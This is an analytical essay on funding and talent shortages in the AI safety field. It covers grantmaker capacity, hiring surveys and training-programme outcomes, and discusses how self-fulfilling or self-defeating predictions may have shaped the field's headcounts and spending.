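The funding surplus lasted about a year for many applicants. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and by July 2023 one alignment researcher reported that grantmakers in the field, who had long complained of a lack of good projects, now mostly lacked money. This report was based largely on word of mouth, but Lightspeed Grants also received about 600 applications and could fund only a small share of them. In September 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that over the next six months the fund would be short $450,000 a month, and its sister fund for community projects $550,000 a month.

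The first shortfall came to $2.7 million over six months. That was large for the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid out an average of about $490,000 a month between May 2023 and March 2024, but it was less than half a percent of the $700 million that Open Philanthropy planned to give that year. The shortfall arose partly because the two funders had decided to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting the fund directly and would only match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million.

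At the same time, Open Philanthropy couldn't find enough staff to give its money away. Ajeya Cotra, then its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, wrote that all its AI teams were quite understaffed and couldn't assess every plausible grant. By October, according to *New roles on my team*, it was hiring for more than 20 roles across its work on catastrophic risks and had just added three in technical safety. Two grantmakers could therefore have given opposite but accurate answers in autumn 2023 about whether AI safety was short of money or people.

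That September, a review of the funding situation tentatively suggested that AI safety's funding gap was temporary and about to close. Over the next two years this proved right for the field's total income, with Open Philanthropy's grants growing sharply in 2025, but wrong for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose giving fell to $1.2 million that year.

Organisations that Open Philanthropy didn't support also stayed short of money. In January 2025, after helping to allocate a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, Todd estimated that applicants whose type of work Good Ventures had stopped funding had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as everyone else's. He expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years. MIRI's experience fits that forecast, although its largest new gift came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also funds Good Ventures.

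The staff shortage lasted too. Berger attributed Open Philanthropy's slow spending on technical safety in 2024 partly to "difficulty making qualified senior hires". Cotra led the technical programme that year and has since left. The evaluation group METR lists Cotra among its technical staff in the profile *Ajeya Cotra*.

### The shortage of grantmakers

The claim now is that AI safety lacks people who can decide where money should go. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide were working full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and warned that confidence in it was low.

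If the ten funders that Manifund tracks give the $1.7 billion it expects for 2026, each of the 30 to 60 grantmakers will be responsible for an average of $28 million to $57 million. Their workload depends on the number and difficulty of grants as well as their size, so these averages alone don't prove a shortage of grantmakers. For example, Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution was more than four times the total value of the 820 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years.

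Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than it had planned to. For each grantmaker it didn't hire, he said, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually stayed in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a likely reason for the shortfall, which is that applicants need both knowledge of AI safety and professional experience, and few programmes prepare people for the job.

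The best numerical evidence comes from one group, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, reported that the team had tripled in size in a year, apparently from one grant investigator to three. It made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025, or about $40 million per investigator in 2024 and about $47 million in 2025. Mendel also reported that the team thought "the distribution of impact per dollar" had stayed about the same.

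If that judgement is correct, it is strong evidence of a shortage. A team that has already funded all the best projects must accept weaker ones as it spends more, so its average grant should get worse. If the average stayed level while spending grew more than threefold, the team could have made many more good grants in 2024. Mendel gives an example of how extra staff might find them. A researcher asked for $10,000 to run an experiment, and after several conversations Mendel recommended $1 million for something more ambitious. The researcher and a colleague later founded Theorem, a company that uses mathematical proof to check software.

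But the people who judged the quality of the grants had also chosen them, and they published their view in a post meant to recruit colleagues. Most of the 2025 grants were also less than a year old, too recent for anyone to know their results. The 2022 review of Open Philanthropy's forecasts had found that its investigators were only moderately good at telling which events would happen, so they could easily have missed a decline in quality. Theorem's success with investors is weak evidence that it makes AI safer.

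Some readers thought the team's standards were the problem. One, who had been on three calls with Coefficient Giving, wrote that most of its grantmakers lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. If so, the grantmakers could have kept their standard unchanged and still missed the most valuable work.

The figures also don't show that hiring caused the increase, because Open Philanthropy decided to spend much more on technical safety in the same period and the field had more researchers to fund. Extra staff probably made the extra grants possible, but one team and two years of data aren't enough to separate the effect of staff from that of a larger budget. A fairer test would be to have outside experts score a mixed sample of grants from both years, without knowing the dates, once the projects had finished.

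Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied to Muehlhauser with a different objection. Alexander could immediately name five organisations that might each use another $10 million well. The fund's temporary grantmakers, many with limited experience in AI safety, spend a month or two investigating and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that either this works, and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it doesn't, and the fund is doing harm and should stop.

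Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still be able to use more money because it wanted other donors, because its extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because the funder's staff had not yet reviewed it. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time identifying missing organisations and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than assessing applications. So grantmakers are scarce for creating new organisations, but a funder willing to accept less careful investigations could give more to existing ones with its current staff.

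Coefficient Giving has since moved partly in that direction. By September 2026, it says, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and it had approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It had also made most of its largest ever grants for catastrophic risks that year. These changes helped it commit far more money than in 2025, so its procedures must have been partly what was limiting its grantmaking. It still calls staff time the main constraint. The two years after Muehlhauser's post end in May 2028, and Anthropic's donors may have made the shortage much worse by then.

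### What leaders expected to lack

The leaders' surveys also covered which kinds of people would be needed. In 2018, respondents could pick up to six types that would be needed over the next five years. The table shows how many chose each type for their own organisation and for effective altruism as a whole.

| Type of person | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
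|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Managers | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations staff | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Machine learning and AI experts | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Philosophers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In both surveys, leaders ranked policy experts as the movement's greatest need, but few wanted them for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours noted that it was unclear whether the leaders wanted these experts to join governments, work at outside policy organisations or found new ones. A survey of existing employers can reveal a need that none of them intends to meet without showing who will create the jobs.

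The jobs did appear, mostly after 2022. Stephen McAleese's counts show clear growth in AI governance, though they make it look faster than it was. The prediction of demand for AI experts was also right, since the technical field grew from about 30 researchers in 2017 to several hundred by 2022.

The need for managers has been the most consistent. Managers ranked near the top in both surveys, and in November 2020 Todd included managers who could train new people among the movement's main needs. Safety teams were still looking for managers in 2024 and 2025.

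The surveys were less reliable about needs that could change quickly. In 2016 organisations wanted web developers, but a year later nobody named them as a need for the wider movement. Calls for operations staff, who run offices, budgets and hiring, nearly doubled between 2017 and 2018. Leaders who were asked about the next five years may have been thinking mainly of the posts they were trying to fill at the time.

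Later surveys drew on a similarly narrow group. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered 25 people at a meeting of effective altruist leaders. The researchers sent a shorter version to other organisations to get a broader view, but only seven replied.

### What safety teams expected to lack

For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews in early 2024 with senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. The staff sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, "connectors" come up with new research directions, and "amplifiers" are good communicators who manage people and projects.

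Safety teams at the leading AI companies mainly wanted experienced iterators. So did organisations with fewer than ten staff, although they were generally short of money as well. Those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. Few organisations were looking for connectors, because the founder of a typical small group was already one. The interviewees didn't agree on what the field would need in future.

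One of the report's authors said that many interviewees had wanted, for example, 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and only one or two connectors. A year later, McAleese counted 50 technical researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the largest organisation on the list. A research leader who asks for 50 people is describing how many experiments are waiting, rather than how many vacancies there are.

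An employee of Anthropic, whose interpretability team studies how AI models work internally, commented that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. The author replied that each manager allows a team to hire five to ten more iterators, so a training programme should still produce many more iterators than managers. Both claims could be true, but a shortage of managers would leave those iterators without jobs.

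That seems to have happened. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations still wanted iterators but couldn't take on many junior ones because they lacked senior supervisors. They hired mainly people who could already work independently, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. In governance, many technically strong candidates didn't know how government worked, so the need for policy expertise that leaders had reported in 2017 remained.

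A reader asked whether anyone had checked the 2024 report. John Teichman, who wrote the update, said that MATS had not done so formally, but he thought the report's findings were "directionally correct" and suggested checking the update's findings in two years. The update's findings include two testable predictions. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

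Meanwhile, more people had responded to the calls for help. *New talent is coming to AI safety* concluded that "the talent is arriving", based on interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, so the interviews can't show how many people are arriving or how many find work.

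### From nonprofits to companies

Predictions about where people would work are rarer than predictions of shortages. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, several key researchers had left MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute for Google DeepMind and OpenAI by early 2017. A researcher who moved from a modestly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would add roughly ten times as much to the article's spending total as before, although the number of people in the field would not change.

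The article said the company teams might keep growing, but noted that no company had promised this. It also said technical research might end up in a handful of major teams, which would make it easier for researchers to talk to each other but might give them less reason to work with people elsewhere.

Company teams did keep growing, but whether they came to dominate the field depends on who is counted. McAleese listed 55 of 277 technical researchers (20%) at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2022, and 85 of 604 (14%) in 2025. The share fell partly because the later list covered small organisations better. Replacing McAleese's 2025 company count with Olson's 2026 count of 373 safety staff at four companies raises the share to about 42%, although Olson probably used a broader definition of safety work.

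OpenAI lost a large number of safety researchers in 2024, but many of them continued the work elsewhere. Of the staff who left that year, Jan Leike and John Schulman went to Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence, and Daniel Kokotajlo started a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

### Graduates of training programmes

MATS has published the most figures on where its graduates go. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of the 72 alumni who answered a survey were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems. Only 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer.

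The figure has barely changed since. In its call for applicants to the summer 2026 programme, MATS said that it had trained 446 people and that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. A later call applies the 80% only to people who graduated before 2025. That allows for the time graduates need to find jobs, but it leaves out those who faced the shortage of supervisors. If 80% of all 446 worked in the field, that would be about 357 people, equal to 59% of the number of people on McAleese's 2025 technical list. Some work in policy or in academic groups that McAleese missed, but MATS probably also defines safety work more broadly than McAleese does.

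A more detailed survey from the third quarter of 2025 is hard to use. MATS warned that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. The survey's table implies that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily or many respondents are in the wrong one. The text also gives a different figure for safety organisations, 50% to over 80%.

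An independent researcher avoided the problem of missing replies by looking up the profiles of 647 people from nine programmes, including MATS, and estimated that about 30 of them (4.5%) were working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some people worry that safety training mostly supplies staff to the companies creating the risk, but this estimate suggests that few graduates take non-safety jobs there. However, the researcher judged quickly by eye who counted as working on safety, and the estimate doesn't include people in company safety teams who later move to other work. About 11% had gone on to a second programme, so some graduates still needed more training, or at least hadn't yet found a permanent post.

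Companies now run their own programmes. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's description, says that over 40% of the first group joined Anthropic full time. If that is accurate, Anthropic is using the programme partly as the kind of long job trial that employers told MATS they wanted.

### Government and new organisations

The leaders surveyed in 2017 and 2018 expected a need for people who understood government. They didn't predict that a government would become one of the largest employers of technical safety researchers, as Britain's did after 2023. Before then, technical researchers mainly chose between companies, universities and nonprofits, and none of the early surveys asked how many would work for a government.

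Some people have since moved the other way. Geoffrey Irving, who will run Resolution, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before that. Resolution has $160 million, nearly two and a half times the institute's annual budget, so it may be able to recruit from both government and companies.

Coefficient Giving hopes that many others will follow. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders, and wrote that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. It gave no target for how many would leave. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, but they were at the start of their safety careers. Employees of leading AI companies may have to give up much higher salaries, though those with valuable shares can better afford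 to.

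## When predictions change what they predict

In 2015, 80,000 Hours told its readers that the causes effective altruists supported, including AI safety, were short of people and would probably stay that way. Any reader who believed this and retrained as a researcher made the prediction slightly less accurate. A prediction is reflexive if it makes its own outcome more likely (self-fulfilling) or less likely (self-defeating). An outcome ratio can't show this effect, because it compares the prediction with what happened, not with what would have happened if it hadn't been published.

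### The bank run and the counterfactual

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. So many of them rush to withdraw their money that the bank fails. The rumour was false at first and came true only because people acted on it. Merton noted that astronomers don't have this problem, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true.

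Self-fulfilling predictions are hard to detect. If a rumour that a bank will fail causes it to fail, whoever started the rumour can cite the failure as proof of having been right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposed a test. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to do well, and the pupil does. The expectation was self-fulfilling only if the pupil would have done worse had the teacher expected less. Otherwise, the teacher had recognised the pupil's talent.

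Biggs added a second condition, that at least some of the people involved don't realise their belief caused the result. A funder who announces a budget and then spends it doesn't meet this condition, because the funder knows who decided the spending. The first condition is still a useful test for any prediction.

### When a public forecast can still come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not produce valid forecasts, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani described this regress in *Reflexive Prediction*, their reply to a philosopher who they thought had misunderstood their solution to it.

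They had published the solution in 1954, the same year that Herbert Simon published a similar one for election forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain it with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome it would cause, both from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the outcome equals the forecast. The curve begins on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

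The simplest case is a straight line:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast

Suppose someone publishes a forecast, *F*, of how many AI safety researchers there will be in three years, and the forecast itself affects that number. If a forecast of zero would lead to *a* researchers, and each additional researcher in the forecast changes the outcome by *b*, then the outcome is *a* + *bF*. For the forecast to come true, *F* must equal *a* + *bF*, so *F* = *a* / (1 − *b*). If *a* is 400 and *b* is 0.2, a forecast of 400 leads to 480 researchers, but a forecast of 500 comes true. If *a* is still 400 but *b* is −0.5, a forecast of 400 leads to only 200 researchers, and the forecast that comes true is about 267.

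Morgenstern's regress can converge. In the table, *a* is 400, and the forecaster repeatedly replaces each forecast with the outcome it would cause.

| *b* | Successive forecasts | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400, 480, 496, 499 | 500 |
| −0.5 | 400, 200, 300, 250, 275 | 267 |
| −1.2 | 200, 160, 208, 150, 220 | 182 |

When *b* is between −1 and 1, the forecasts approach the correct one. When *b* is −1.2, a correct forecast exists, but each revision is further from it. When *b* is 1, there is no correct forecast, because the outcome is always 400 higher than the forecast. In reality the supply of possible researchers is limited, so the line would eventually flatten and meet the diagonal.

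*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank's model predicts that a borrower may default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own predictions produce. The forecasts of 500 and 267 are stable in this sense. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model doesn't change the data too much. In the linear example, this condition corresponds to *b* being between −1 and 1.

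If people's response to a forecast changes sharply at some threshold, every possible forecast may turn out wrong. Suppose funders stop paying for training programmes once the published forecast reaches 500 researchers. Any forecast below 500 leads to 550 researchers, and any forecast of 500 or more leads to 450, so no forecast comes true. A forecaster who tossed a coin to choose between 499 and 500 would be about right on average, but each forecast would be off by about 50.

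Perdomo (2025) proved a much more general version of this result in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that are right on average, as long as outcomes have upper and lower limits. This holds even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be almost useless, because they can pass every test of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The method needs many observations of how people respond to forecasts, but the AI safety community has only two detailed headcounts.

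Other economists have found limits to the 1954 result. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people respond, including how much they believe the forecast. A correct forecast could therefore exist without anyone being able to find it.

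### What *b* would mean for researcher numbers

Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. People who choose a career by neglectedness are hermits, because a forecast that a field will have many researchers gives them a reason to work on something else. People who want colleagues, a mentor and a choice of employers are trackers, and the same forecast would encourage them. *b* is negative if hermits respond more strongly and positive if trackers do.

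Palacio-Vera finds that when a large share of the group are hermits, a public forecast can be correct if a private one can, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. When everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends mostly on whether people believe the forecast. In that case, a widely trusted prediction that AI safety will boom could cause the boom, even without a good reason to expect one.

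Nobody seems to have estimated *b* for AI safety, and one forecast with one outcome isn't enough to estimate it. Stephen McAleese's 2022 curve gave 484 technical researchers for 2025, and the later count was 604. If the forecast had no effect, *b* was 0 and *a* was 604. If *b* was 0.2, *a* was about 507, and if *b* was −0.5, *a* was 846. All three pairs of values fit the data perfectly. For this forecast, *b* was probably close to zero, since it appeared in a forum post whose readers were mostly interested in AI safety already. Claims that a careers organisation repeats for years could have a larger effect.

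### How a shortage can become a surplus

Economists have studied a similar problem in the market for engineers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains it with the "cobweb" model. When the United States founded NASA in 1958, demand for engineers rose suddenly, but training new ones took about four years. Salaries jumped and employers complained of a shortage. The high salaries drew more students into engineering, and they entered the job market together four years later. Salaries fell, people began to talk about a glut, and fewer students enrolled, which led to the next shortage.

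In the model, students expect today's salary to last until they graduate. Salaries can then swing above and below their long-run level, with each swing half the size of the last, as the forecasts in the table do when *b* is −0.5. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* warns readers against making the same assumption as the students and advises them to look at a profession's average earnings over time.

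The evidence for the cobweb model is good but not conclusive. The economist Richard Freeman developed it for engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) and earlier work. A thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated his analysis for 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986. The model followed actual enrolment closely. But *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that a model in which students try to forecast future demand also fits the data reasonably well. Booms and busts could therefore come mainly from changes in demand rather than from students misjudging it.

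Petroleum engineering shows how fast the supply of graduates can respond to higher salaries. According to *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018), companies raised starting salaries early this century after decades of little hiring. Two leading university departments tried to limit the rush of students, but others admitted them instead. By 2015 there were five times as many graduates as in 2005–2006. This was more than companies were hiring, and oil prices had fallen.

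Freeman and Salzman also describe the false alarms of the 1980s, when company leaders and government officials misused evidence to claim that America was running out of scientists and engineers. The head of the National Science Foundation eventually apologised for the agency's part. Employers benefit from more applicants, so their reports of shortages deserve some suspicion. Most reports of shortages in AI safety also come from employers and funders.

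AI safety has shown part of the cobweb pattern. The employers who had asked for many more researchers in early 2024 had too few supervisors by late 2025 to take on many junior ones. But they still wanted experienced staff, so the problem may be a lasting mismatch between the people available and the people needed. Trainees may also have come because of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, rather than any report.

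The second half of the cycle, in which a surplus of candidates puts people off applying, hasn't clearly appeared. The training programme MATS still had far more applicants than places in 2026. To test for a cobweb, researchers would need yearly numbers of applicants and vacancies at each level of seniority, and the dates of the main reports of shortages. If there is a cobweb, applications should rise after a report, graduates should arrive one training period later, and applications should then fall. But training takes from a few months to the five years of a doctorate, so the waves might overlap too much to see.

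### Careers that relied on FTX money

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund's announcements led people to expect far more money for AI safety. A forum commenter later recalled that many people had quit their jobs to start new organisations, including high-paying jobs they had taken so they could donate. When the money disappeared with FTX's collapse that November, these people were still there, and grantmakers could fund a smaller share of them. The commenter had no data but guessed that "maybe 100s" had made career sacrifices that they would regret without the money.

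The expectation that funding would be plentiful increased competition for it. People who thought grants would be easy to get applied for them, and some former donors gave up the salaries they had donated from. These changes would have made the prediction partly self-defeating even if FTX had survived. FTX collapsed because of fraud, not because of the prediction, but the changes made the resulting shortage worse.

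Some people certainly relied on the money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had not received some or all of what the fund had promised them, and from those who wanted to set money aside to return to FTX's creditors. It later recorded $753,162 in grants for individuals to change career plans after the collapse. If the grants averaged $10,000 to $30,000, they would have supported 25 to 75 people. Not all of these people worked on AI safety, since the programme also covered pandemic prevention and community building, and they may not all have left a job because of FTX. *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* is a first-hand account by one grantee whose project lost its expected funding.

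Based on the fund's own figures, "hundreds" is possible but rather high for AI safety alone. By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI safety had received about $32 million by August, roughly a quarter of that. If it also received a quarter of the grants, it got about 65, and each would have had to draw about three people out of other jobs to reach 200. The number of people who moved would be higher if it included those drawn by later grants or by the hope of a grant they never got, and lower if some grants went to people already in the field.

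ChatGPT is a serious rival explanation for the crowded grant rounds of 2023. It came out less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and some of the new applicants must have been responding to progress in AI. But it can't explain why anyone left a job between February and October 2022. Employment histories for that period would give a better estimate, especially if researchers compared Future Fund applicants with similar people who didn't apply.

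The fund's application records would allow an even better comparison. The fund accepted 69 of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call, or 4%, and must have narrowly rejected some others. Comparing the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected with those it narrowly accepted would show how much a grant mattered. This wouldn't measure the effect of the general optimism, which reached both groups. Measuring that would require asking applicants when and why they decided to change careers. Their answers would be less reliable now than in 2022, because they know what happened afterwards.

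### Giving before the Anthropic donors

Jeff Kaufman drew the opposite lesson from a prediction of future wealth. He usually gives away half his income, but in December 2025 he considered using savings to give more before Anthropic's employees could sell their shares. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next. A donor with $200,000 could give it all at once or split it evenly between the two years.

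| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Give $200,000 at once | $1.2m | $10.0m |
| Give $100,000 each year | $1.1m | $10.1m |

The $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's budget if given in the first year, but only 1% if given in the second. If a given percentage increase is equally useful in either year, the money does about nine times as much good in the first. Giving earlier can also help the charity grow enough to use the later money well. Kaufman regretted not having supported 80,000 Hours more before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

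The prediction of a jump in funding is partly self-defeating, because the jump would shrink if many donors followed this advice. If they moved $2 million from the second year to the first, the charity would receive $3 million and then $8 million. Its funding would grow less than threefold instead of tenfold, and the next donor would have less reason to give early. But a charity that used the early money to hire managers might attract more donations later, which would make the jump larger.

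One commenter doubted that the opportunity was so large, because big funders such as Coefficient Giving and GiveWell could also see the Anthropic money coming. Ideally, they would already have moved their giving to the years when it did the most good. The strength of the effect also depends on how many people believe the prediction. Another commenter thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public, and a donor who agreed would have had less reason to spend their savings.

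Kaufman's post shows only one donor's intention to give earlier. Coefficient Giving, a far larger funder, provides better evidence. It raised its commitment to GiveWell in July 2026 and cited the expected money as one reason.

Individual donors may have had other reasons to give in 2025. Starting in 2026, American law reduced the value of deductions for people in the top tax bracket from 37 cents per dollar donated to 35 cents, which gave them a small reason to donate before the change. People who expected advanced AI soon also had a reason to give quickly, whatever happened to Anthropic.

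Donation records from 2024 to 2028 could help separate these causes. The tax change would affect only donors with very high incomes, while Kaufman's argument applies to everyone. If people gave early because of Anthropic, the increase should also be larger for the kinds of work they expected its employees to fund, such as technical safety research, than for campaigns to pause AI. The later years matter because donors who gave earlier, but no more in total, would give less afterwards.

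### Low headcounts as a recruiting argument

A headcount describes the present, but people use it to predict how much difference they would make by joining. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, argued in a 2023 post that far more people should work on alignment because so few did. 80,000 Hours published its estimate of 400 people in January 2023, alongside its advice to look for neglected problems. If such arguments work, low figures attract people and so become out of date, which means *b* is negative in the linear example.

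The effect could be too strong if people kept using old figures. McAleese's 2025 recount found about 1,100 technical and non-technical people combined, though part of the increase came from better coverage. Anyone still relying on the figure of 400 would have thought the field was little more than a third of that size. Like engineering students who look only at today's salaries, too many people might respond to conditions that no longer exist.

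There is very little evidence of how many people the figures persuaded. Gavin Leech wrote that low headcounts had helped make the case for working on AI safety, which shows that people used the argument but not that it changed anyone's career. A low figure could even discourage some people by suggesting that there were few jobs or mentors.

The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of the headcounts from that of ChatGPT, which appeared weeks before the figure of 400 and months before Aschenbrenner's post. AI safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences also multiplied after 2022, but most of their authors had no visible ties to the community and may never have seen its headcounts. They were more likely responding to the new importance of language models.

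80,000 Hours could measure the effect with an experiment. It estimated that the field had 400 people, with a range of 200 to 1,000. It could truthfully tell some randomly chosen visitors that the field might have as few as 200 people and others that it might have as many as 1,000. It could then compare how many in each group applied for career advice, and later how many took safety jobs. If the higher figure led to 40 fewer people joining, *b* would be about −40/800, or −0.05.

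Such an experiment would probably underestimate the effect. Biggs notes that it is hard to change people's beliefs in an experiment, and a single sentence on a website is less persuasive than hearing the same number from friends for several years. The experiment would still be much better evidence than a growth curve, which can't separate the effect of the headcount from the effects of everything else that happened in 2023.

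### Funders who forecast their own spending

When Coefficient Giving predicts that it will commit $1 billion to AI safety in a year, it also decides whether to do so. Announcing the figure could make it more likely to come true, because grantees prepare larger proposals, the funder hires staff to assess them, and missing the target would be embarrassing. Funders can do both what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, which is predicting the world as it is, and what they call steering, which is changing the world to fit the prediction.

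Scoring forecasts for accuracy can then reward the wrong thing. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version, a forecaster announces a probability of 0.5 + *θ*, and the true probability is 0.5 + *μ* + *εθ*, where *ε* is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. The forecast is exactly right when *θ* = *μ* / (1 − *ε*), which has the same form as *a* / (1 − *b*). If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, that forecast is 75%.

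But the forecaster can get a better Brier score by announcing 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The expected score is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the accurate forecast (lower is better). The exaggerated forecast makes heads more likely, so the result is easier to predict, and this outweighs the penalty for overconfidence.

A grant investigator who forecasts an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" a grant is in a similar position, because recommending the renewal would improve the investigator's score whatever the quality of the grantee's work. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff did this, and the scores seem to have influenced their work too little to tempt them.

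*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines ways to remove the incentive. One is to have the forecaster choose the best prediction as if the outcome were fixed, then choose again as the outcome changes. Another is a prediction market in which each trader has too little influence to move the outcome. Such a market should settle close to a forecast that comes true. The play-money market on the Long-Term Future Fund's spending had very few traders, so it was a poor test of this idea.

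The spending records contain only weak evidence that predictions influenced spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals never fell below its estimates from 2019 to 2024, as would happen if the fund treated its estimates as promises. But its main round in 2026 far exceeded the estimate, so the estimate didn't limit spending. Jaan Tallinn's public minimum for 2024 may have influenced spending more, because he had committed to a formula in advance.

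Funders don't always predict their own spending accurately, even though they control it. The Navigation Fund apparently never gave the yearly sum it had announced, and Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose steeply in 2026 after its chief executive had warned that they might not.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the same earlier decision produces both a forecast and the spending that follows. If a board has already approved a budget of $100 million, announcing it informs outsiders but doesn't change what the funder spends. Events such as the release of ChatGPT can also raise both a funder's forecasts and its spending. By Biggs's test, the announcement matters only if the funder would have spent a different amount without it.

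Dated internal budgets would provide the missing comparison. If spending followed the private budget when it differed from the public figure, the announcement probably had little effect. If spending moved towards the public figure, especially through a rush of grants at the end of the year, the funder was probably adjusting its spending to match the forecast. Any study would also have to check the quality of the year-end grants, because a funder could make its forecast accurate by approving projects it would otherwise have rejected.

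## Whether the errors lean towards optimism

Taken together, the AI safety community's predictions about itself don't lean towards optimism. Of the 26 with a usable outcome ratio, 11 were too high and 15 were too low. The direction of the error depends mostly on who made the prediction and what they were predicting.

The table separates plans from trends and outsiders' forecasts, and splits the plans into three kinds. A target is the size or income an organisation hoped to reach, a budget is what it expected to spend, and giving is what a funder said it would give. The Long-Term Future Fund's plan counts as a target because the fund had to raise the money first. Where a prediction was a range, the ratio uses the midpoint.

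| Made | By | Kind | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio | Counting boundary changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Todd | trend | $1.09bn given in 2025 | about $2bn | 1.84 | possibly wider |
| 2022 | McAleese | trend | 484 technical researchers in 2025 | 604 | 1.25 | wider |
| 2022 | McAleese | trend | 24 technical organisations in 2025 | 67 | 2.79 | wider |
| 2023–24 | forum reader | forecast | $137m from five funders in 2024 | $95.8m | 0.70 | for some funders |
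| 2024 | Manifold traders | forecast | $8m–$10m from the Long-Term Future Fund | $5.4m | 0.60 | no |
| 2026 | forum reader | forecast | $100bn–$200bn pledged from Anthropic wealth | $178bn | 1.19 | narrower |
| 2015 | MIRI | target | 10 researchers | 7 | 0.70 | no |
| 2016 | MIRI | target | $750,000 raised | $589,248 | 0.79 | no |
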